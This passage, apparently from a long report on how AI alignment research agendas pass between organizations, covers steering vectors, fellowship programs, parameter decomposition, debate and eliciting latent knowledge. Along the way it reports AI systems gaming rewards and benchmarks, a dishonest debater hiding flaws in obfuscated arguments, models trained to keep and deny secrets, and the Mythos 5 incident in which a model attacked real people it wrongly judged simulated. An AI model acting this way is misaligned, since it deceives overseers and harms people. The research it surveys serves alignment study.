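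They also found that adding an unwanted trait's vector during training could stop the model from acquiring the trait. The vector already pushes the model in the direction the data would, so training changes the model itself less. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the trait, but was more likely to make the model less capable.

By summer 2025, steering had spread to several MATS streams. Neel Nanda's fellows used it to make models behave in tests as they would in real use. Joe Benton's fellow mapped the personas a model can adopt and found a direction that controls its willingness to play a role. Fabien Roger's fellow steered models by changing their weights directly. Turner's own fellows worked on three projects, none about steering. In two, they changed training prompts to try to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. In the third,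 they found that training a model only on its final answers can still make its written reasoning less revealing.

These projects are still about how rewards shape a model's behavior, which was shard theory's question, but none of the published descriptions mentions shards. The later steering research would make just as much sense if shard theory were wrong, so it is extraction. The agenda doesn't quite count as orphaned, because it was developed by a loose group of researchers rather than by an organization that later left it. The group's best-known member moved on to other questions.

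Steering spread easily because a fellow could make a vector in an afternoon, see at once whether it worked, and measure its effect on models anyone could download. Shard theory had no comparable test of whether a model's values had formed the way the theory described.

### Students of agent foundations

In January 2025 Demski took on four students through AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers join a project leader's team. The team worked together until April, and most of the students planned to continue at a weekly meeting. Two of the four coauthored a paper with him.

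Demski has since become a MATS mentor as well. MATS's page *Abram Demski* says applicants should be able to read and write mathematical proofs, and estimates their suitability as roughly their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. Someone strong in one but very weak in the other would struggle, which limits the supply of candidates. Listing a stream also doesn't guarantee that a fellow will join it. One winter 2026 poster showed how an agent's present and future selves can get stuck distrusting each other, a subject very close to Demski's, but MATS didn't publish the mentors' names with that cohort's posters.

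In another version of his stream, Demski now gives lower priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something slightly closer to what happens in frontier labs. His stated reason is progress toward realistic models, but the change may also make the work easier to explain to applicants.

Vanessa Kosoy took fellows at MATS in earlier years and offered places through PIBBSS in summer 2026. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and experience proving original theorems. Fellows would choose from Kosoy's list of projects, most of which involved explaining an existing idea in the learning-theoretic agenda more fully or rigorously than anyone had before. These explanations are useful even if the fellows never return to the subject. The best fellows might get a paid position at CORAL, a small organization that supports the agenda.

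Funding for these programs is uneven. For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL, $200,000 for AI Safety Camp and about $1 million for PIBBSS (SFF, 2025). Nearly all of the PIBBSS money depended on other donors matching it.

### AFFINE

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) began as an attempt to give several MIRI researchers a shared organization after MIRI let them go. One of its organizers wrote in a comment on MIRI's newsletter that it applied for money on their behalf and received fairly little, so the researchers kept applying separately. In 2025 SFF recommended two grants totaling $244,000 for AFFINE. It recommended $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research program alone, half of it through MIRI, so its recommenders were willing to fund this kind of research without an umbrella organization.

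AFFINE then turned to recruiting. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* proposed bringing about 35 people to a chateau in the Czech countryside and supporting around ten of them for another 11 months. It also estimated for donors how much of the project's full value each level of funding would achieve.

| Budget | What it would pay for | Share of full value |
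|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | One organizer's time while larger funders decided | 6% |
| About $180,000 | The month-long seminar | 44% |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal fellowship | 70% |
| About $1.6 million | The full year-long fellowship | 100% |

One commenter questioned the large jump between $180,000 and $240,000. An organizer replied that the extra money would cover very small stipends for perhaps three to seven fellows, and conceded that the estimates probably overstated what a tight budget could achieve. A private donor paid for the seminar, which took place in spring 2026 with thirty participants. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Ngo.

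Several researchers supported the proposal because they were unhappy with existing programs. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, often had the impression that MATS graduates hadn't even heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Kaarel Hänni thought almost all the other programs were producing programmers for the labs and low-quality conference papers, with PIBBSS the main exception. Sandy Tanwisuth, one of Ngo's MATS fellows in 2025, valued the empirical programs but wanted a separate route for exploratory work, because pressure to produce measurable results had hurt Tanwisuth's own research.

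These are personal impressions written in support of a fundraising appeal, and Bushnaq and Hänni both later mentored at the seminar. But the MATS poster lists also show that the program has supported little agent foundations research.

Johannes Mayer, another researcher, thought AFFINE might have the opposite weakness. He wrote that people who find alignment too hard often retreat into studying mathematics because they at least know how to make progress on it. He thought the organizers weren't clear about which skills they needed to teach. The organizers replied that they would put a lot of effort into teaching research skills but didn't expect most participants to acquire them.

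The seminar's organizers told participants that nobody would judge them on what they produced. The participants didn't believe this at first and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. About halfway through, the organizers stopped the program to tell participants they were concentrating far too much on presentable results. The organizers concluded afterward that it helped most to tell participants directly to study the whole problem and not attempt anything they could finish in a month.

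AFFINE also tried to work around the shortage of mentors. Participants used an app to list topics they could explain, and they learned more from one another than from the senior researchers. Such peer teaching could matter a lot for a subject with few experts, though someone still had to teach the participants the subject first.

A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. MATS fellows gave their program 9.2 on the recommendation question in winter 2023–24, so high scores don't show which approach produces better researchers. Counting how many participants still work on alignment theory after a year or two would be more informative. The organizers plan a second seminar for January 2027 and want to start a longer fellowship. In AFFINE's latest funding request,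 the core team asked for two months of pay at minimum wage.

### Whether fellows adopt agendas

During the main phase, most fellows work on a mentor's agenda. This is clearest in streams connected to frontier labs. In one group of MATS streams, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch their own. They try projects for about a week, then state their preferences. The researcher who pitched the chosen project makes the main decisions about it.

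This arrangement is efficient, and the results can be immediately useful to the lab. Anthropic's testing tool Petri, for example, was a MATS fellow's project in summer 2025. Fellows from these streams often go on to jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood. But the people proposing the projects already have jobs and agendas, so an abandoned agenda can be taken up only if one of them, or an unusually confident fellow, still cares about it.

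Anthropic both selects and supervises the fellows in its own program, whereas MATS can choose mentors from outside the labs when its advisors think an area is neglected.

Fellows provide extra labor, but supervising them takes mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, 95 percent of MATS mentors said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects. A researcher working alone on an agenda that its founding organization has left is hurt most by such a delay, but also gains the most if a fellow stays.

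Fellows' later work is a better test of adoption. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, long enough to count as sustained work. Its autumn announcement says over 80 percent of fellows receive an extension, but its summer 2026 page says roughly 80 percent of those who apply for one are accepted, so the share of all fellows may be lower. MATS also reports that 80 percent of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have cofounded active AI safety startups. Neither figure shows how many continued the agenda they worked on as fellows.

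In an older MATS survey, from 2024, 72 alumni responded, or 46 percent of those from the first four cohorts. Almost half of the respondents were employed or interning in alignment, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. One was turning an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project. Another had joined MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which MIRI dismissed that year, so even a fellow who commits to an agenda can lose the job that goes with it.

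Several MATS alumni had started organizations, including Timaeus. Its founder thought that something like its agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. In this case the fellowship helped establish a new agenda, but the alumni outcomes MATS published include no equally clear case of a fellow taking over an existing agenda that its founding organization had left.

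Mateusz Bagiński was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 under the former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He stayed in the alignment field, decided that theoretical work such as agent foundations was its most important neglected part, and later created AFFINE's seminar. He now spends much of his time finding and teaching other people who might do the research.

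## Teams that carry an agenda to a new employer

Founders who take an agenda to a new employer already know it, whereas a fellow has to learn it before continuing it. Two alignment agendas have moved this way. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, went from Apollo Research to the interpretability company Goodfire. Geoffrey Irving has taken debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, then to UK AISI and now to Resolution.

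### Splitting up the weights

Lee Sharkey did some of the early work on sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's activations, but grew dissatisfied with them. Sharkey wanted to break up the parameters instead, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Lucius Bushnaq had meanwhile been working on a theory of how to decompose networks, Sharkey told Filan in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) combined their ideas.

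APD treats all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers and is designed to express it as a sum of lists, called components, one for each mechanism. The components should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original parameters, and minimal, meaning that as few as possible matter for any one input. Each should also be simple, which APD measures by the rank of its matrices, roughly the number of independent things a matrix does to its input.

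Suppose a network has a single matrix that doubles the first number it receives and multiplies the second by five. The matrix can be split into two rank-one components that add up to the original, one that does the doubling and one that multiplies by five. For the input (1, 0), only the doubling component matters, because the other outputs zero. Leaving the matrix whole would also be faithful, and minimal too, since there would be only one component to use. But that component would have rank two, so it would be less simple.

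During training, APD runs the network twice on each input. After the first run, it estimates how much each component contributed by using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. The second run uses only the components with the highest estimates, and APD then adjusts them to bring their output closer to the original network's.

Filan asked whether such components really exist in the network or are just the nicest way to describe it. Sharkey was undecided, and thought that even for a hand-designed network, the "true" explanation might only be the shortest and simplest one. The question matters most for safety on unfamiliar inputs, where a neat description of past behavior could stop being accurate.

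### From toy networks to a small language model

APD needed too much memory for large networks because each component is as big as the whole network, so a hundred components take up a hundred times as much memory. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* how their previous method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), avoided this by splitting each weight matrix into much smaller rank-one pieces. SPD also replaced APD's gradient estimates with a second network that learns to predict how important each piece is for a given input.

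To test those predictions, SPD weakens the supposedly unimportant pieces and checks whether the output changes. Removing them all at once would be a poor test because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the output by 3. SPD therefore weakens pieces by different random amounts. It leaves a piece with importance 1 intact and multiplies a piece with importance 0.3 by a random number between 0.3 and 1.

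Random amounts can easily miss the most damaging combination. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, also searches for combinations that change the output as much as possible, and trains the pieces to withstand them. Another new term in the training objective discourages pieces from being active too often, since a piece that is always active may serve several functions.

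Researchers had previously used SPD on toy networks and on one layer of a small language model. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, except the parts that turn words into numbers and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up having any effect. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each position in a text, or about 2 percent of those 10,000.

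The pieces reproduce the model's behavior fairly well. With all of them in place, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. The figure fell to 27 percent with random weakening, and to 8 percent with only the pieces rated above 0.5 in importance. A model makes most of its progress early in training, so these percentages exaggerate the loss in performance. On the usual measure of prediction error, the original scored 2.71 and the randomly weakened version 2.84.

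Deliberate attacks did more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, on a scale where 0 means no change and erasing all the weight matrices gives about 67. The change was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, and 25 after 160 steps. So some pieces that the method rates as unimportant can still matter a great deal in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but they don't claim to have reached the right amount.

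They also compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a network's layers with simpler functions. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD needed fewer active parts to reach the same accuracy. It lost this advantage when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on.

VPD had a clearer success with attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The team used it to find computations spread across several of a layer's subunits, which earlier methods had struggled to separate. As a proof of concept, the team also used its understanding of the pieces to rewrite how the model predicts emoticons. The method has advanced well beyond toy networks, but a frontier model is thousands of times larger than this one, so nobody can yet use it to check a frontier model for deception.

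### Apollo's loss and Goodfire's gain

APD had five authors: Dan Braun, Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Sharkey. By May 2026 Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey were at Goodfire. They and Oliver Clive-Griffin, who also worked there, were the core contributors to a later paper. Its other authors were three researchers at MATS and an independent researcher, Linda Linsefors.

It is harder to establish why Apollo stopped. Filan's introduction mentions only that Sharkey had recently left. The method then worked only on toy networks and could have contributed little to the subjects Apollo turned to, such as scheming, which suggests that Apollo narrowed its focus and dropped interpretability. But the researchers may equally have decided to leave first, and Apollo may have reorganized around the people who stayed without ever deciding against the agenda.

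Goodfire's interest is easier to understand, since interpretability is its business. The introduction to the May 2026 paper justifies the work by what it could let engineers do, such as edit a model precisely or predict how it will behave on new kinds of data. Those abilities would be useful for safety, but customers who don't worry about AI risk would want them too. The research problem did not change with the move, and the researchers may still be motivated by safety, but the work no longer needs that motivation to attract funding.

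### Why honest debaters should win

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems trained to win the debate give competing answers to a question and take turns criticizing each other. A human judge then decides which was more truthful and useful. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win even when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone.

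Suppose the judge needs to know the sum of 1,024 numbers but has time for only a few additions. One debater claims that the sum is 50,000, and the other disagrees. The first debater must state a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to 50,000. If the original claim was false, at least one of the new totals is also false, and the opponent picks it. They split that half the same way, and after ten rounds a single number is left, which the judge can look up. This exposes a false claim, while an honest debater's totals hold up whichever halves the opponent picks.

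Irving and colleagues made this precise using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can only check a written proof from one expert can settle problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which theorists believe is much larger.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture. It got 59 percent right on its own, and 89 percent when two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing the pixels.

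Because perfect debaters don't exist, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, all at DeepMind, designed versions of debate in 2023 in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses far more. These versions did not solve a problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the game with the sum, the honest debater can always work out which half is wrong. For other questions this may be impossible. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor between 2 and its square root, then splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor.

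The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but to identify it, it would have to find the factor, which could take longer than the age of the universe. If it guesses, it has an even chance of being right in each round, so its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the factor is either. It only has to produce an argument too big for anyone to search. This is called an obfuscated argument, and a judge who sees the honest debater fail to find the flaw may conclude that there isn't one.

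Irving was at UK AISI in 2025 when he, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a reply called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, as before. The estimator now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find a false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

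In the example, the estimator can assign a 50 percent probability to each half of the range. That is enough to cast doubt on the original claim, and a prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't reliably say which estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning can easily violate it. If an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps, an estimator that treats the steps as independent and is 99.9 percent sure of each will be only 37 percent sure of the whole argument. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that tolerates small errors, and it isn't known whether every important truth about an AI system has one.

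### From Sequent to Resolution

Irving left DeepMind for the British institute in December 2023. Clark (2026) reported in June, in *Import AI 461*, that members of the institute's Alignment Team had teamed up with Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn, to start a nonprofit called Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch because a friend's startup was already called Sequent. Three of the seven founders, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute, and the other four came from Timaeus.

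Irving's reason for working on debate has changed little since he was at OpenAI. He told Reed (2026), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he and Amodei had disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained to behave well would keep doing so as it became more capable. Amodei thought it would. Irving still doubts it, partly because of his work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The team had trained Sparrow to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

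Resolution considered joining a lab, which would have given it access to frontier models and a view of how companies train them. It stayed out partly because of the narrowness that Irving criticizes in the labs' research, and partly because "We might need to yell." It expects some of its results to be obstacles that show alignment is difficult, and thinks it would be easier to publicize them from outside. As an outsider, it may not get the best models. It plans to invest in security so that companies will trust it with them, but admits that a company may be unwilling to share a model or not free to do so.

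At its launch, Resolution wanted the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and $100 million to $150 million in initial funding. It planned to raise at least ten times as much if it could show that many lines of research were progressing in parallel. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, more than the initial target. Resolution announced that $108 million of this is a base and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while Demski and his donor needed about six months just to transfer $100,000.

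### What Timaeus adds to debate

Timaeus is known for applying singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, to neural networks. Many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behavior, and the theory describes how this affects what the network learns. Watanabe's central result assigns each region of possible parameter settings a score called its free energy:

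free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average error in that region, and λ (the learning coefficient) measures complexity. A low λ means many nearby settings work about equally well. Learning favors the region with the lowest free energy.

Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.02 and a λ of 5, and an accurate one has an error of 0.01 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution scores about 55 and the accurate one about 148, so the network should learn the crude one, which has the lower score. With 20,000 examples, the scores are about 450 and 398, so it should learn the accurate one. A network can therefore switch abruptly between solutions as the amount of training data grows, and someone who could predict these switches could intervene in time. The theorem describes an idealized form of learning, but companies train networks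 by a different procedure, so its use on real models depends on experiments.

Resolution expects learning theory to identify what can be adjusted in training, but not how to set it. Debate could supply the settings, since it is meant to tell good behavior from bad when people can't. Learning theory might in turn show whether ordinary training leads to honesty in debate. If it doesn't, a proof that honesty is the best strategy is worthless. Resolution also wants to bring in game theory, ARC-style heuristic arguments and other subjects, each under a research director who has considerable freedom and reports to Irving.

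The argument for doing this in one organization is speed. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will manage only a handful of exchanges. The founders had already worked together while they were at the institute and Timaeus, but they haven't yet published a debate protocol that uses singular learning theory.

### The bet on automated research

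Most of the money is for people and for AI systems that do research alongside them. Resolution's launch statement cited the rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and an AI system's recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. The organization wants AI systems to propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run experiments and check proofs, while experienced researchers choose the definitions and decide which theorems matter.

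Theory is supposed to make this safer as well as faster. An AI system that only tries to raise a benchmark score can find ways to cheat, as Anthropic's automated researchers did. If it also has to supply a theory that predicts the result, people have a second way to catch false progress. But the theorems will describe simplified models of training, so even a correct proof will need an experiment to show that it applies to real training.

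Some of the best objections to automating alignment research come from Resolution founders Irving and Pfau, who coauthored *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with Bowkis, Buhl and others. The paper argues that automated research could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Many alignment research tasks lack clear criteria for success, and people may not notice the mistakes. Resolution cites the paper and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

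By early December 2026, half a year after its launch, Resolution had announced its grant and opened its first round of hiring but appeared to have published no research. That is a short time for a new organization that works on theory. Irving told Reed that useful results could include showing that one family of training methods works while another runs into a particular obstacle, so a good early sign would be a result specific enough for a lab to act on.

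### What stayed at the institute

The institute still does alignment research, though most of its recent publications are about the behavior of existing models. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings* listed one vacancy under Alignment, for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. The institute was also still looking for a research director.

That month, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a July incident in which an AI model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test the institute was running. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behavior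 in models from other companies.

None of the report's six authors is among Resolution's founders, so the institute has kept people who can do serious alignment work. But they are investigating what a model did, while the departed theorists were trying to prove in advance what a training method would do. The institute doesn't seem to have said how many members of the original Alignment Team remain, or whether any of them still work on debate.

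### Whether a move counts as adoption

If adopting an agenda means giving it sustained working time, Goodfire and Resolution are adopters. They pay people to work on the agendas, and those people know the work better than any successor could. Someone also had to be persuaded in each case, since Goodfire could have hired other interpretability researchers and Coefficient Giving could have spent $160 million on something else.

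Most people who believe in the agenda after a move already believed in it before. Four organizations have employed Irving while he worked on debate, so counting each as a separate adopter would count his conviction four times. An employer may also be more interested in the person than in the agenda. Irving advised UK AISI on many subjects, and by the end he was spending only about a fifth of his time on alignment.

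The old employer's later work is more informative. Irving told Reed that safety researchers at the labs overestimate how much their agendas depend on them, and that if they left, the lab would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree. DeepMind's work on debate supports him. In 2024, after he had left, Zachary Kenton and colleagues there tested debate with language models as debaters and judges. It led to more accurate judgments than hearing from a single AI adviser assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer, though it didn't always beat letting the judge answer alone. Apollo is a counterexample, since by May 2026 it no longer listed an interpretability team.

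The other sign that an agenda has convinced people is that newcomers take it up. Parameter decomposition has gained several newcomers since APD, but the three from MATS worked alongside the founders, as fellows usually do. A 2025 paper by Christensen, which Bushnaq and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence because none of their team seems to have written it. It used SPD to study only a toy transformer and one layer of GPT-2 small, a modest start, but somebody outside the founding team thought the method worth trying.

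Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, so it will have fewer chances to win over beginners. It acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers may make it harder for others to find founders for new organizations. Those few researchers could otherwise have taken over an agenda that had lost its team.

A relocated agenda is also still at risk if its team moves again. If Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey left Goodfire, the company would have to decide whether to continue the work without them. Anyone who took over would at least have the team's public code and written instructions for training a decomposition, which is more than Demski has had time to prepare for a successor.

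## How one agenda was divided: eliciting latent knowledge

Irving and the parameter decomposition researchers each moved a whole agenda, but eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC posed in 2021, was split among several groups. Researchers at Berkeley, Google DeepMind and EleutherAI each worked on part of it, as did several fellowship scholars, while ARC kept working on the theory. The outside groups mostly study how well a method works on the models they have. ARC wants a method that would work on any model anyone might train, and very few people outside ARC have joined that work.

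### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the predicted video. A sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and then feeds the camera a false picture would look just as good on video as one that keeps the diamond safe.

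To predict that false picture, the system must also have predicted that somebody would tamper with the camera, and this is its latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A truthful "no" would be enough for people to reject the plan, even if they didn't understand how the theft worked.

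People can write reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those answers right. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. A "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when an honest answer matters most. Any mistakes in the training answers would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

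### Four proposals and their counterexamples

ARC tests ideas with a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which the method could produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible, but the reporter's answer must be plainly false and the system must have the knowledge to answer correctly. One such case is enough to reject the proposal. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterward, leaving too little time to develop another. The standard also lets them test ideas on simple imagined examples without waiting for experiments.

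The simplest proposal is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. This fails because a human simulator, which answers as a human observer would, also gets the easy questions right. The builder can then ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the training answers. If the camera's software has 100 flaws, an observer might think of only three and be fooled when the operator exploits another. A reporter that imitates the observer would now make mistakes in training. But a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, would answer correctly in training and still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

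The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. The breaker points out that training a network to predict something may take much less compute than producing an explanation people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the compute needed for training, so people could exhaust the budget before they learned everything the predictor had learned.

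The builder can also search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the picture that predicts best contains nothing people would recognize as a diamond, so they can't use it to tell whether the diamond is safe.

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year on either solving the problem or understanding why it was hard. Their game had no dataset to work on and no score to improve, so researchers who wanted those had to change the question.

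### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley asked whether a language model's activations contain the answers to yes-or-no questions, and whether a method could find them without being told any answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced their method, contrast-consistent search. A method that needs no human judgments would be valuable because training on them can teach a model to repeat errors that people don't notice. Burns later became first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper.

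The method turns each question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then removes the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations, so that the word itself is less of a clue. Finally it trains a probe to assign each statement a probability of being true. If those probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training minimizes the average over all questions of

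loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term penalizes a probe for being undecided. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across six models and ten question sets, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They were also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and they stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to answer incorrectly. This last result comes closest to ARC's problem, because the probe recovered answers the model wasn't giving. However, a probe that gets everything backward can have an equally good loss, so the loss can't be used to tell which group of statements is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated each probe using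 whichever labeling was more accurate.

### Features other than knowledge

Contrast-consistent search relies on Burns and colleagues' expectation that few other features in a language model are consistent in the way truth is. DeepMind's *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana". A probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the word is present, and reverses them when it is absent, has a loss of zero, so a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found knowledge.

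The DeepMind researchers also tested whether training would find such useless probes in practice. When they added one of two random words to each text, many probes learned to tell the words apart instead of answering the question. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, many probes predicted her opinion. The researchers concluded that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

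A probe that predicts Alice's opinion is a simple version of ARC's human simulator. The experiment was artificial because the researchers put the opinion in the prompt themselves, but it produced in an existing model the kind of failure that ARC had worked out in a thought experiment about a vault.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly repairs the method by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately before training the probe. This makes distractions such as the random words less prominent. The revised method doesn't solve ARC's original difficulty, which is distinguishing what a model knows from what it predicts someone else would say.

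### Quirky models

Of the outside groups, EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open AI models, came closest to continuing the agenda. It took up the problem for nearly the same reason as ARC. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says the problem seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment, because people can't be sure of recovering knowledge that a system has and they don't.

Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI needed models that reliably gave wrong answers while still representing the right ones internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they used 12 datasets to train models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on the models' activations from prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts with it.

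They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between the untruthful and truthful settings, a measure similar to the PGR in the weak-to-strong experiments. On questions harder than those in its training data, the probe recovered 75 percent.

This probe learned from correct answers to easier questions, which is essentially the first proposal that ARC's breaker defeats. Recovering 75 percent of the gap is a good result for someone who wants a useful tool for current models, but by ARC's standard the method had already failed, whatever percentage it recovered. The experiment was also easier than the vault in one important way, because people could readily understand and check everything the models knew.

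Mallen and colleagues also tested a simple form of anomaly detection, an approach ARC had proposed for the same problem. They compared a model's activations with those from trusted examples and flagged unusual ones. The method distinguished untruthful from truthful behavior with a score of 0.95 out of 1.

### Models trained to hide a secret

By 2025 researchers had begun training models to conceal what they knew. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play a version of Taboo in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. Cywiński and Ryd were fellowship scholars, and their coauthors were Nanda and Rajamanoharan of DeepMind.

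They could recover the word both by prompting the model and by examining its activations. One technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer to show which words are most likely at that point. They also used sparse autoencoders, a tool that DeepMind's team had given a lower priority two months earlier but that people close to the team still found useful.

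*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added two kinds of model to the Taboo one, partly because people can sometimes guess the Taboo word from its hints. One kind follows an instruction hidden in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits, and never reveals the instruction. The other gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing the user's gender. In most of the tests, the best technique was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, which requires no understanding of the model's internals.

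Cywiński and colleagues studied techniques for eliciting hidden knowledge because preliminary evidence suggested that models might deceive their operators or keep secrets from them. A company that tests models before release would want these techniques even if it rejected ARC's worst-case reasoning, so this work is extraction. The secrets they studied were also simple, such as a single word or the user's gender, whereas ARC's hardest counterexamples involve knowledge that people have no words for.

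Researchers have continued in the same direction in 2026. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate personality inside the model to reveal what the model knows. Two related projects, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, instead train separate decoders to interpret activations. *MechELK* (2026) tests another approach on three open models and uses EleutherAI's quirky models as one of its benchmarks. One of its measures is the share of questions for which the method recovers the correct answer. Calculating this share requires someone to know the correct answers, and nobody does in ARC's vault example.

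### Heuristic arguments

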